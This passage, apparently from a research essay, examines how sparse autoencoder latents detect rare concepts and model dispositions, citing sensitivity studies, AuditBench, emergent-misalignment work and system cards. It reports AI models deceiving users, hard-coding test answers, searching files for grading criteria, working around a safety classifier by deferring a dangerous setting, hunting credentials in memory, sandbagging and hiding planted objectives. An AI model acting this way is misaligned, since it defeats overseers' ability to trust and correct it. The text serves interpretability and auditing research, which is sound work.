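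Enrichment is most useful when researchers know the general subject but not the specific concepts within it. Anthropic's team wanted latents about biological weapons, but did not have to decide in advance that one should be about modifying pathogens. However, Muhamed and colleagues warn that unrepresentative seed data can produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts or inherits the seeds' biases.

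Enriching many topics at once can reduce the dependence on a single guess. If 100 topics each make up one token in 100,000 of general text, giving each of them 0.5% of the training set would make them all 500 times more frequent and leave half of the set for general text. A concept outside all 100 topics would become half as frequent as before, so the dictionary would be slightly less likely to have a latent for a danger nobody had listed.

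## Testing whether a rare latent fires when its concept is present

Wider dictionaries and enriched training text can add latents for rare concepts, but a latent does not help a search if it does not fire when its concept is present. Feature absorption is one cause of this failure. In dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents, a small change of wording can also drop a latent from the active set.

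### Latent sensitivity

The texts on which a latent fires most strongly can show that it fires when the concept is present, but not how many other texts containing the concept it missed.

In July 2024, Anthropic looked for relevant texts on which latents failed to fire. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 short passages, about 20 million tokens in total, for their relevance to each of four concepts on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then checked whether each concept's latent fired on the passages rated 9 or 10. The latents for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of them. The neuroscience latent, for example, missed a passage about nerve fibres that fail to grow through a scar in the central nervous system. Too few passages concerned the fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, to test its latent.

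This result depends on the label as well as the latent. If "neuroscience" is too broad a description of what the latent represents, the latent is right not to fire on some neuroscience texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests latents without using labels. For each latent, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which it fired, asked for ten similar texts, and measured the share of these on which the latent fired. In a Gemma dictionary with about a million latents, most of those tested scored well. But of 1,347 latents with high explanation scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

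When a latent failed to activate, the new text was rarely a poor example of the concept. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and they gave 83% of real examples the same rating.

A narrower version of the test uses paraphrases. The *latent sensitivity* of latent $i$ is the probability that it stays active when someone rewords a text on which it was active:

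$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the latent fires on text $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. If a latent fires on 20 texts and on 45 of their 60 paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.75.

The sensitivity test starts only from texts that already activate the latent, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the latent detects its concept reliably. For example, a latent that fires on a tenth of all texts about ghost orchids, and on every paraphrase of those texts, has a sensitivity of 1 but a recall of about 10%.

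### Width and active budget in GPT-2 dictionaries

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured latent sensitivity in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. They called a latent rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, and common if it fired on at least half.

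The first experiment increased the width from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and the active budget $k$ from 32 to 128 together. The average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95. Common latents have an advantage on this measure because a latent that fires on half of all vectors will often fire on unrelated text too. The average for latents between the two groups fell by about as much as for rare latents, from 0.683 to 0.617, so the loss was not confined to rare latents.

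To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues trained three dictionaries at each combination of three widths and three budgets. Each figure below is an average over all the dictionaries with that setting.

| Setting | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| $k$ = 32 | 0.645 |
| $k$ = 64 | 0.591 |
| $k$ = 128 | 0.497 |
| Width 3,072 | 0.575 |
| Width 6,144 | 0.589 |
| Width 12,288 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cost 14.8 percentage points. The three widths differed by only about 1.9 points, with no steady trend.

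The active budget $k$ also changes which latents count as rare. In a dictionary with 12,288 latents, the average latent can fire on at most 0.26% of vectors when $k$ is 32, which is below the range for the rare group, and on at most 1.04% when $k$ is 128, which is within that range. Part of the 14.8 points may therefore come from comparing different latents.

### How a change of wording silences a latent

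Huang and colleagues explain the loss by how a TopK dictionary selects its active latents:

1. The encoder gives every latent a score for the activation vector.
2. The dictionary keeps the $k$ highest scores and rejects the rest. It also silences any selected latent whose score is zero or below.
3. A paraphrase produces a slightly different vector, so all the scores shift a little.
4. A latent far above the cutoff keeps its place. A latent just above it can fall below and go silent.

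Suppose only the 128 highest-scoring latents can fire on a given text. A latent for orchids ranks 128th with a score of 2.05, and the next latent scores 2.00. On a paraphrase of the text, the orchid latent scores 2.03 and the other scores 2.06. The orchid latent no longer fires, although the evidence for orchids has hardly changed.

Such near-ties become more common as $k$ grows. The last selected score and the first rejected one differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of texts at $k$ = 32 and on 54% at $k$ = 128. Huang and colleagues also sorted cases into eight equal groups by how far the latent's score lay above the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of latents were no longer selected on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. These groups include latents of all frequencies, not only rare ones.

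The contrast probably overstates how well distance from the cutoff predicts a dropout. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include selected latents whose scores were already zero or below on the original text. In the paper's direct measure, which compares a case that dropped out with one that stayed, the one that dropped out was closer to the cutoff 73% of the time. The eight groups would imply about 90%.

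Competition from other latents also can't explain all of the dropouts. In the third group from the cutoff, the average rank fell from 88th to 120th, still within the top 128, yet 83% of the latents dropped out. Many of these probably stayed in the top 128 but had scores of zero or below.

### Training latents to keep their place

Huang and colleagues tried to repair the problem with an extra loss term, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. For each latent active on the original text, it compares the latent's score on the paraphrase with the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff there:

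$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max\big(0,\;\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_i(x')$ is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight rival scores that gives more weight to the highest. The penalty is zero if the latent's score exceeds that average by at least $\gamma$, set to 0.01. The weight $\lambda$ balances the penalty against the reconstruction error.

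They compared it with several alternatives on the texts they used to choose the settings. The table shows three of the methods next to ordinary training.

| Training | Sensitivity of rare latents | Reconstruction error | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Reward agreement between the two active sets | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
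| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

On 1,712 new text pairs, rank stabilization raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points. This is the fairer estimate because those texts were not used to choose the method. The same ordinary dictionaries scored 0.585 on the first set of texts and 0.467 on the second, so absolute sensitivity depends heavily on the texts.

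Huang and colleagues also tested rare latents on a paraphrase of a different text as a control, and the comparison casts doubt on the gain.

| Rare latents active on | Ordinary training | Rank stabilization |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the same text | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| A paraphrase of another text | 45.2% | 50.7% |

The gap between the two rows grew by only about one point, so most of the improvement may come from latents that fire more readily on any text, which would not help a search. The paper mentions a separate check in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, but gives no figures.

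The repair also worked less well on other models. It added 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracted 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer texts had near-ties at the cutoff.

### Latents that fire less than once in 200 vectors

In these experiments, a "rare" latent fires on between one vector in 200 and one in 20. Huang and colleagues left out rarer latents because there were too few cases to measure them. This excluded about 8,800 of the 11,900 alive latents in the dictionary with 12,288 latents. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens is 5,000 times rarer than the one-in-200 cutoff, so the results provide no evidence about how reliably a latent for it would fire.

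Extrapolation could go wrong in either direction. A latent for an unusual name might score far above the cutoff whenever the name appears, and so still fire on any paraphrase that keeps the name, while a latent for a subtle intention might barely pass the cutoff even on clear examples.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* covers somewhat rarer latents, with a minimum of 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, or about one firing per 133,000 tokens. In the million-latent Gemma dictionary, sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing rate (−0.06). This is weak evidence against a steep decline in sensitivity as latents get rarer within that range, because the study's filters had removed most of the dictionary's latents.

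Another limitation is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens in each text and gave the dictionary only the average. A concept present on one token of a 30-token text then contributes only a thirtieth of its usual strength, so the test is better evidence of whether a latent detects the subject of a whole text than of whether it detects a brief mention. A search for rare concepts would normally check every token separately.

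Researchers could test latents for rare concepts by writing their own texts instead of waiting for the concepts to turn up. They could write about several hundred concepts of known frequency, paraphrase the texts, and check every token to see whether the concept's latent fires. This would measure how often each latent fires when its concept is present, including on texts that had not activated it before.

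### Dictionaries without a per-token cutoff

JumpReLU dictionaries use a threshold for each latent instead of fixing the number of active latents, and BatchTopK dictionaries switch to a single threshold for all latents after training. In both designs, higher-scoring latents can't keep a trained latent from firing, but it still won't fire if its own score is below the threshold.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Among the 10% of cases nearest the firing threshold, 61.8% of latents stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% among the 10% farthest from it. Rank stabilization would not suit a JumpReLU dictionary, because it does not select latents by rank.

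Small additions to a text can also silence latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in dictionaries that don't fix the number of active latents. Adding one to five adjectives typically silenced 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. Of the silenced latents that had been active on the text at an earlier layer, about 80% had scores close to the threshold on the noun. Because adjectives add meaning, these figures may not apply to paraphrases.

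The two main studies appear to disagree about the effects of both width and active budget. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that sensitivity fell with width in seven designs, including TopK. In JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at one million. This is compatible with the small effect of width in GPT-2, where the widths differed only fourfold instead of about sixteenfold. On Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues saw a drop from 0.672 to 0.647 when they quadrupled the width and kept $k$ at 64.

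The disagreement about the number of active latents is harder to resolve. At a fixed width, the earlier study found that sensitivity rose with this number. The two studies probably disagree because they chose texts differently. The earlier study started mostly from each latent's strongest examples, which lie far above any cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every text on which a latent was active, however weakly.

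### Choosing the active budget

In a finished dictionary, raising $k$ never stops a latent from firing, because it only allows more latents to fire. Suppose an orchid latent ranks in the top 32 on 50 of 100 texts about orchids and between 33rd and 128th on another 30, with a positive score each time. It fires on 50 texts when $k$ is 32 and on 80 when $k$ is 128. Its recall improves, but its measured sensitivity may fall, because the 30 extra firings are weak and a paraphrase can easily remove them. Huang and colleagues trained a new dictionary for each value of $k$, so the latents also changed, and their results can't separate the effect of raising $k$ from the effect of changing the latents.

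A very small budget can also make latents mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained dictionaries on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With a budget of 11, the dictionary learned every feature correctly. Every latent mixed several features when the budget was 5, but many were still correct when it was 18. Mixing gave the dictionary with a budget of 5 a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one built from the true features with the same budget (4.88). They conclude that most dictionaries in common use have too small a budget.

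Reconstruction error is therefore a poor way to choose $k$ for a search. In the GPT-2 dictionaries with 12,288 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the error from 1.35 to 0.89, which favours the larger budget, but average sensitivity also fell, from 0.645 to 0.497. If a latent for the target exists with 95% probability, a searcher recognises it with 90% probability, and it fires on a relevant text as often as the average sensitivity suggests, the chance of finding the target from one text is 55% with the smaller budget and 42% with the larger. A team training a dictionary for a search should compare several budgets by how often latents for known rare concepts fire on reworded texts and on unrelated ones.

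## Searching for rare dispositions

The latents tested so far respond to subjects that a text mentions, such as orchids or neuroscience. Safety researchers also want to know what a model would do, such as whether it would deceive a user if it stood to gain. Even if a dictionary has a latent that fires reliably whenever deception comes up, it may not show whether the model tends to deceive.

### Concepts, acts and dispositions

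Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the latents for deception and power-seeking that they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model trained on novels and court reports has to represent lying in order to predict the text, whether or not it ever lies.

A search for deception can therefore have different targets.

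| Target | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A news story describes a fraud | Often, in ordinary text |
| Act | The model tells a user that a program passed its tests when it failed | In the model's own conversations, perhaps very rarely |
| Disposition | The model would hide failed tests if it expected nobody to check | In the model at all times, but visible only when the condition holds |

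A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A model can have one before those conditions ever occur, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. A dictionary decomposes the model's activations, which depend on the text the model is processing. If nothing in that text meets the conditions, the disposition may leave no trace in the activations, so the dictionary could miss it even though it is present in the model's weights.

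### How often a disposition shows itself

Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000, and the average conversation has 1,000 tokens, so deception occurs once in 100 million tokens. If the 50% point is about one over the number of alive latents, a dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents for a 50% chance of capturing the deception. That is 8.5 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary has. Collecting at least 100 examples of deception with 95% probability would take about 11.7 million conversations.

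Developers have reported unwanted acts at similar rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion averages 1,000 tokens, that is less than once in 10 million tokens. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke a rule and then hid it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. That rate is no higher than the one in the example.

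The frequency of an act per token combines two probabilities:

$$f = \frac{P(\text{condition}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{condition})}{\text{tokens per conversation}}$$

One model might encounter the condition in one conversation out of 100,000 and always deceive when it does. Another might encounter it in one out of 1,000 and deceive 1% of the time. Both deceive once in 100 million tokens. But if researchers know the condition and include it in every test conversation, the first model will deceive every time and the second once in 100 conversations. The frequency of a disposition therefore depends on which conversations we measure it in.

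A dictionary's detection limit applies to how often a behaviour occurs in the dictionary's training text. If that text consists only of web pages from before the model's release, it contains no examples of the model deceiving anyone, however often the model does so in deployment.

It is also unclear how to count an act that takes many tokens. If each deception lasts 200 tokens, one token in 500,000 is part of a deception, and the rule would call for only 500,000 alive latents. Templeton and colleagues measured the rule by counting names, which are a few tokens each, so their measurements don't show whether a long episode should count once or 200 times.

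### Reused latents and missing data

The rule will overestimate how many latents are needed if a disposition uses concepts that are common in ordinary text. The best example comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from a narrow set of bad examples and then behave badly in unrelated areas. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

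In ordinary text, the latent that most strongly controlled this behaviour fired most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Such characters are common in fiction, which would explain how a dictionary trained on pretraining text learned this latent without any examples of GPT-4o misbehaving.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

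Other kinds of character also seem to combine shared latents. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared Gemma 3 4B answering as its usual assistant with the same model playing a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. Many of the assistant's latents were also active when the model played a character, along with additional latents for style and subject. At the middle layer, 44 latents were clearly present in both settings. The researchers kept only latents that were active in at least 40% of samples, or 60% for some tokens, so they could not have found a rare latent specific to one character.

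In other cases, no number of latents would be enough. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret password. If the password never appears in the dictionary's training text, the dictionary has no examples of the model's internal response to it. The dictionary might still have a latent for insecure code, which would fire once the password had triggered the behaviour, but a searcher would need the password to observe that.

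The frequency of the act is therefore a poor guide to the dictionary size needed. A better guide would be the frequency of the concepts that the model uses when it acts, but researchers usually don't know those concepts in advance.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To measure how well a search works, researchers can train a behaviour into a model and ask someone else to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had human teams examine a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the teams with AI agents, which made the test on this model repeatable.

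AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising proposed laws on AI. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model further, by one of two methods, to stop it from disclosing the behaviour when asked.

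An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. The dictionary tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active latents on each token, and discarded tokens where these latents had no common theme.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models. The dictionary tool added "little benefit" on any type of model. The most successful tool, at 58.0%, had a second language model write the openings of many texts, which the target model then continued.

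The dictionary did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation:

| Tools | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and dictionary latents | 8 |
| Chat and a model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Chat and generated text openings | 15 |

For a single model, a gain from 1 to 8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models. If the dictionary tool had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result this unlikely would be up to about 35%. Luck is less plausible, though, because in the successful attempts the tool listed latents for AI governance and regulation, and the agent then asked about AI policy.

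Sometimes a relevant latent fired but the agent failed to recognise its importance. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The dictionary tool listed a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

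Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The 50 general prompts probably never involved such a researcher, and neither the dictionary nor any other tool that reads or edits activations helped. The agent did far better with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the behaviour. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

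An earlier test on small Gemma models also found little, with only one of twelve variants above the noise floor. Both tests used dictionaries that other researchers had trained before anyone planted the behaviours, so neither shows what a dictionary trained for the search could do. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a single main model, and they expect better tool design to improve the agent's results. They cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which a simpler tool, chatting with the models, was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

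AuditBench doesn't measure how success depends on rarity, because its behaviours differ in many ways besides how often they appear. Researchers could isolate rarity by planting the same behaviour in a series of models, triggered by a condition that holds in one conversation out of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The success rates across the series would give a 95% point for dispositions, much as the diluted samples did for the swine fever assay.

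### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The dictionary tool in AuditBench used only the altered model. Researchers who also have the original model can rank latents by how much their activity changed and read only the top of the list. This serves a similar purpose to enriching a dictionary's training text, because it makes the relevant latents a larger share of what the researchers examine.

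Wang and colleagues used this approach to find the toxic persona latent. Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents.

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after it learned from bad advice, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model began to misbehave, and subtracted it from the altered models' activations to see whether they stopped. Changing activations in this way is called steering.
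4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and read the texts on which those latents fired.

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, partly because Wang and colleagues had used some of the same misaligned models to choose the latent. But they also report that a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant latents.

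The most useful result on detection limits comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples. Wang and colleagues kept each training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad.

| Bad examples | Data sufficient for misaligned answers | Toxic persona latent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neither | Clearly more active |
| 25% | Health advice | More active |
| 75% | Health advice and code | More active |

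With 5% bad data (300 examples), the latent gave a signal while the standard evaluation still read 0%. The model may already have had a weak disposition that the evaluation was too insensitive to detect, or the latent may have responded to the bad data without any change in how the model would behave.

Another of their experiments supports the first interpretation. A model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks also scored 0% on the standard evaluation while the latent was more active, and other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is only one example, so the latent's false positive rate is still unknown.

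The method normally requires prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, which someone searching for an unknown disposition won't have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step, ranking the latents by how much they had changed, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters were still among the 100 that had changed most, out of 2.1 million, and a person could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon. However, the fine-tuning data replaced the prompts only for ranking, because steering still needs a known behaviour to measure.

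Vetter and colleagues repeated the comparison on their four open-weight models. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents related to safety and to the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

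These cases are favourable because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and Wang and colleagues already knew what the behaviour was. They point out that in such a setting, the bad behaviour should be one of the largest changes inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite further evidence from Minder and colleagues, who identified the subject of a narrow fine-tuning run more accurately from differences in activations than by prompting the model. Narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are easy to read with or without a dictionary.

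Comparisons are less informative after the long and varied training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that this training made some bad behaviours more common, especially cheating on tasks, but had difficulty linking the increases to particular latents. The effect of steering a latent often changed during training, so a rise in its activity had no fixed meaning. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, turning up examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

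A comparison can also miss a disposition that appears only under a rare condition. If none of the texts used for the comparison meet that condition, the latents involved may be equally active in both models. The fine-tuning data is more likely than a general set of prompts to contain texts that do, which is a reason to include it whenever it is available.

### Dictionary latents in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe searches with dictionary latents on its newest models. The Claude Opus 4.6 card lists SAE latents among the practical tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment. The Mythos Preview card gives much more detail, including how Anthropic monitored the model's activations during training.

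For this monitoring, Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its final training. An automated process then used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. Anthropic regularly sampled the model's training transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts by type, and people read the groups that looked most worrying.

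Claude also had to remove groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a story about it. The latents evidently fire on both bad behaviour and descriptions of it, so a second step has to separate the two.

The monitoring found real misbehaviour. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. Anthropic says this was one of many such finds but gives no hit rate, because nobody knows how many cases the monitoring missed.

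Rare acts would be hard to find with this threshold alone. Each latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a cover-up and a latent always fired strongly on cover-ups, the flagged set would contain about 1,000 ordinary transcripts for each cover-up. The search would then depend on how well Claude sorted the flagged transcripts.

Latents can also reveal things that the text does not mention. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to switch it on later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote the comment, which mentioned none of these.

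The latents were less clear evidence of the model's intentions. Anthropic also used a version of the model trained to describe its own activations in words, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

Steering experiments show that a latent that is active during a behaviour may even inhibit it. In another transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, and a latent for unsafe and risky code fired. When Anthropic strengthened this latent, the model stopped searching and often refused to continue. Weakening it also stopped the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, strengthening a latent moderately made the bad behaviour more common, and strengthening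 it further led to refusals.

These results suggest that the filter Wang and colleagues used can discard useful latents. The filter keeps a latent only if adding it increases the bad behaviour and subtracting it reduces the behaviour. The latent for unsafe code would fail this test in the credentials case, even though it helped researchers see what the model was doing. A latent can help detect an act without causing it, so a search should test detection and control separately.

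### Probes and latents

If researchers can name a disposition and collect examples of it, a linear probe is usually the better tool, as the comparison in *Position* suggests. The argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal things nobody has thought to look for. In some support of this, Wang and colleagues say that the dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they made progress faster with it than with simpler methods based on activations. This is their impression of one project, not a controlled comparison, and AuditBench tested discovery more directly with much less success.

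Probes for rare acts are also hard to train because there are so few examples to learn from. If an act occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, finding 50 examples would require going through 5 million conversations. Researchers can write their own examples instead, but a probe trained on them may learn something other than the disposition.

Anthropic had this difficulty when looking for signs that Mythos Preview knew it was being tested without saying so. It built a probe from pairs of invented prompts that differed only in whether they announced a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool that describes activations in words. Nobody knows which was more accurate, but a model that reads an announcement of a test may differ internally from one that silently suspects it.

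Researchers can also combine the two approaches, as Anthropic did in its monitoring. They use contrasting texts to select a latent from an existing dictionary, then read the texts on which it fires to check whether it represents the intended concept. A probe does not come with such a set of texts, but researchers can run it on a large body of text and read the highest-scoring examples.

### Detection without a dedicated latent

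A dictionary might help detect a rare behaviour even without a latent for it. If researchers know which latents are normally active together, they can flag texts that depart from that pattern. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, and it learns only from safe examples.

The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

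1. The language model processes about 206,000 safe examples, and the dictionary converts the activation at the end of each response into latent activations.
2. A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar latent activations and calculates the average for each group.
3. The method keeps only the latents that fire most often on the safe examples, typically 1% to 2% of them.
4. For a new text, it finds the group with the closest average and adds up the differences across the latents it kept.

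If $z_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on text $x$, $\mu_{c,i}$ is its average in the closest group $c$, and $M$ is the set of latents kept, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in M} \lvert z_i(x) - \mu_{c,i} \rvert$$

A high score means the text is unusual. The method discards rare latents, so the dictionary's detection limit for rare concepts matters much less here. An act with no latent of its own can still raise the score by changing how strongly common latents fire.

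Chen and colleagues tested the method on hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The table shows averages over five models with at least 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the share of unsafe texts detected when the method wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

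| Method | AUROC | Unsafe texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, most frequent latents | 0.904 | 47% |
| Dictionary, latents chosen by training | 0.909 | 62% |
| Statistical model of the activations, no dictionary | 0.903 | 61% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Detection without unsafe examples is therefore possible, but the dictionary added almost nothing over a standard statistical model (a Gaussian mixture) of the same activations. The dictionary helped one weaker method, whose score rose from 0.692 to 0.806 when it used latents instead of the original activations.

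The method also scores unfamiliar text as unsafe. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe examples, the AUROC of the simpler version fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, so harmless text often scored as more suspicious than unsafe text.

They corrected this by adjusting the scores in each group using 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROC then rose to at least 0.96 for both dictionary versions. The version with trained latents scored higher than the linear probe on all six models, but the method was now using unsafe examples, which it had previously done without.

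For an act that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, even the better version would produce about 8,000 false alarms for each real case it detected at a 5% false positive rate. Reducing this to ten false alarms while detecting the same share of acts would require a false positive rate of about 0.006%. Performance at 5% is weak evidence of whether the method could achieve that.

Deceptive answers may also be harder to detect than the texts in these tests. Hateful language and attempts to bypass safety training often look different from ordinary conversation, but a lie about whether a program passed its tests can look much like an honest report. Researchers could run a more demanding test with the AuditBench models by fitting the method to ordinary answers from the original Llama model and then checking whether it flags answers in which the altered models show their planted behaviours.

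## Stating what a failed search shows

When researchers search a model for a disposition and find nothing, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks it depends on how likely the search was to find it if it was there. Finding nothing is good evidence of absence if the search would have found the disposition 86% of the time, but very little evidence if it would have found it 21% of the time.

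### The chance of finding what is there

If the model does have the disposition, the chance $d$ of finding it is the product of the three probabilities described earlier: that a latent exists, that it fires on the test inputs and that the searcher recognises it. Each is conditional on the step before:

$$d = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{fires} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{fires})$$

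The probability of firing includes the chance that the test inputs bring out the disposition. If the disposition appears only under a condition that holds in one conversation out of 1,000, a test set of 500 random conversations has a 39% chance of including that condition, so the probability of firing is at most 39%. The probability of recognition depends partly on the latents' labels. *DECODE* (2026) warns that the language models that write these labels are prone to unfaithful explanations, which could lead a searcher to overlook the right latent.

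Let $\pi$ be the probability that researchers gave the disposition before the search. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failed search is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

The values below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| A latent exists | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| It fires on the test inputs | 0.6 | 0.95 |
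| The searcher recognises it | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Chance of finding the disposition | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| A prior of 10% falls to | 8.1% | 1.6% |

None of the three values for the weak search looks alarming alone, yet together they leave the prior almost unchanged.

Repeating a search with the same dictionary helps less than it seems to. Ten independent weak searches would lower the probability from a prior of 10% to 1%. But if all ten use the same dictionary, they share the 50% chance that it has no suitable latent, so the probability would fall only to 5.3%, even with new test inputs and a new searcher each time. Lowering it further would take a different dictionary or method.

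The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows why a failed search should allow for a missed detection. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the possible positions of the wreck by 75,000 points. After each failed search, they lowered the weight of each point according to the chance that the search would have found the wreck if it were there. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), an early search for the flight recorders' beacons seems to have covered the crash site and missed the wreck. If the team had treated that area as cleared, they would not have looked there again. In 2011, searchers guided by the updated weights and using different equipment found the wreck within a week.

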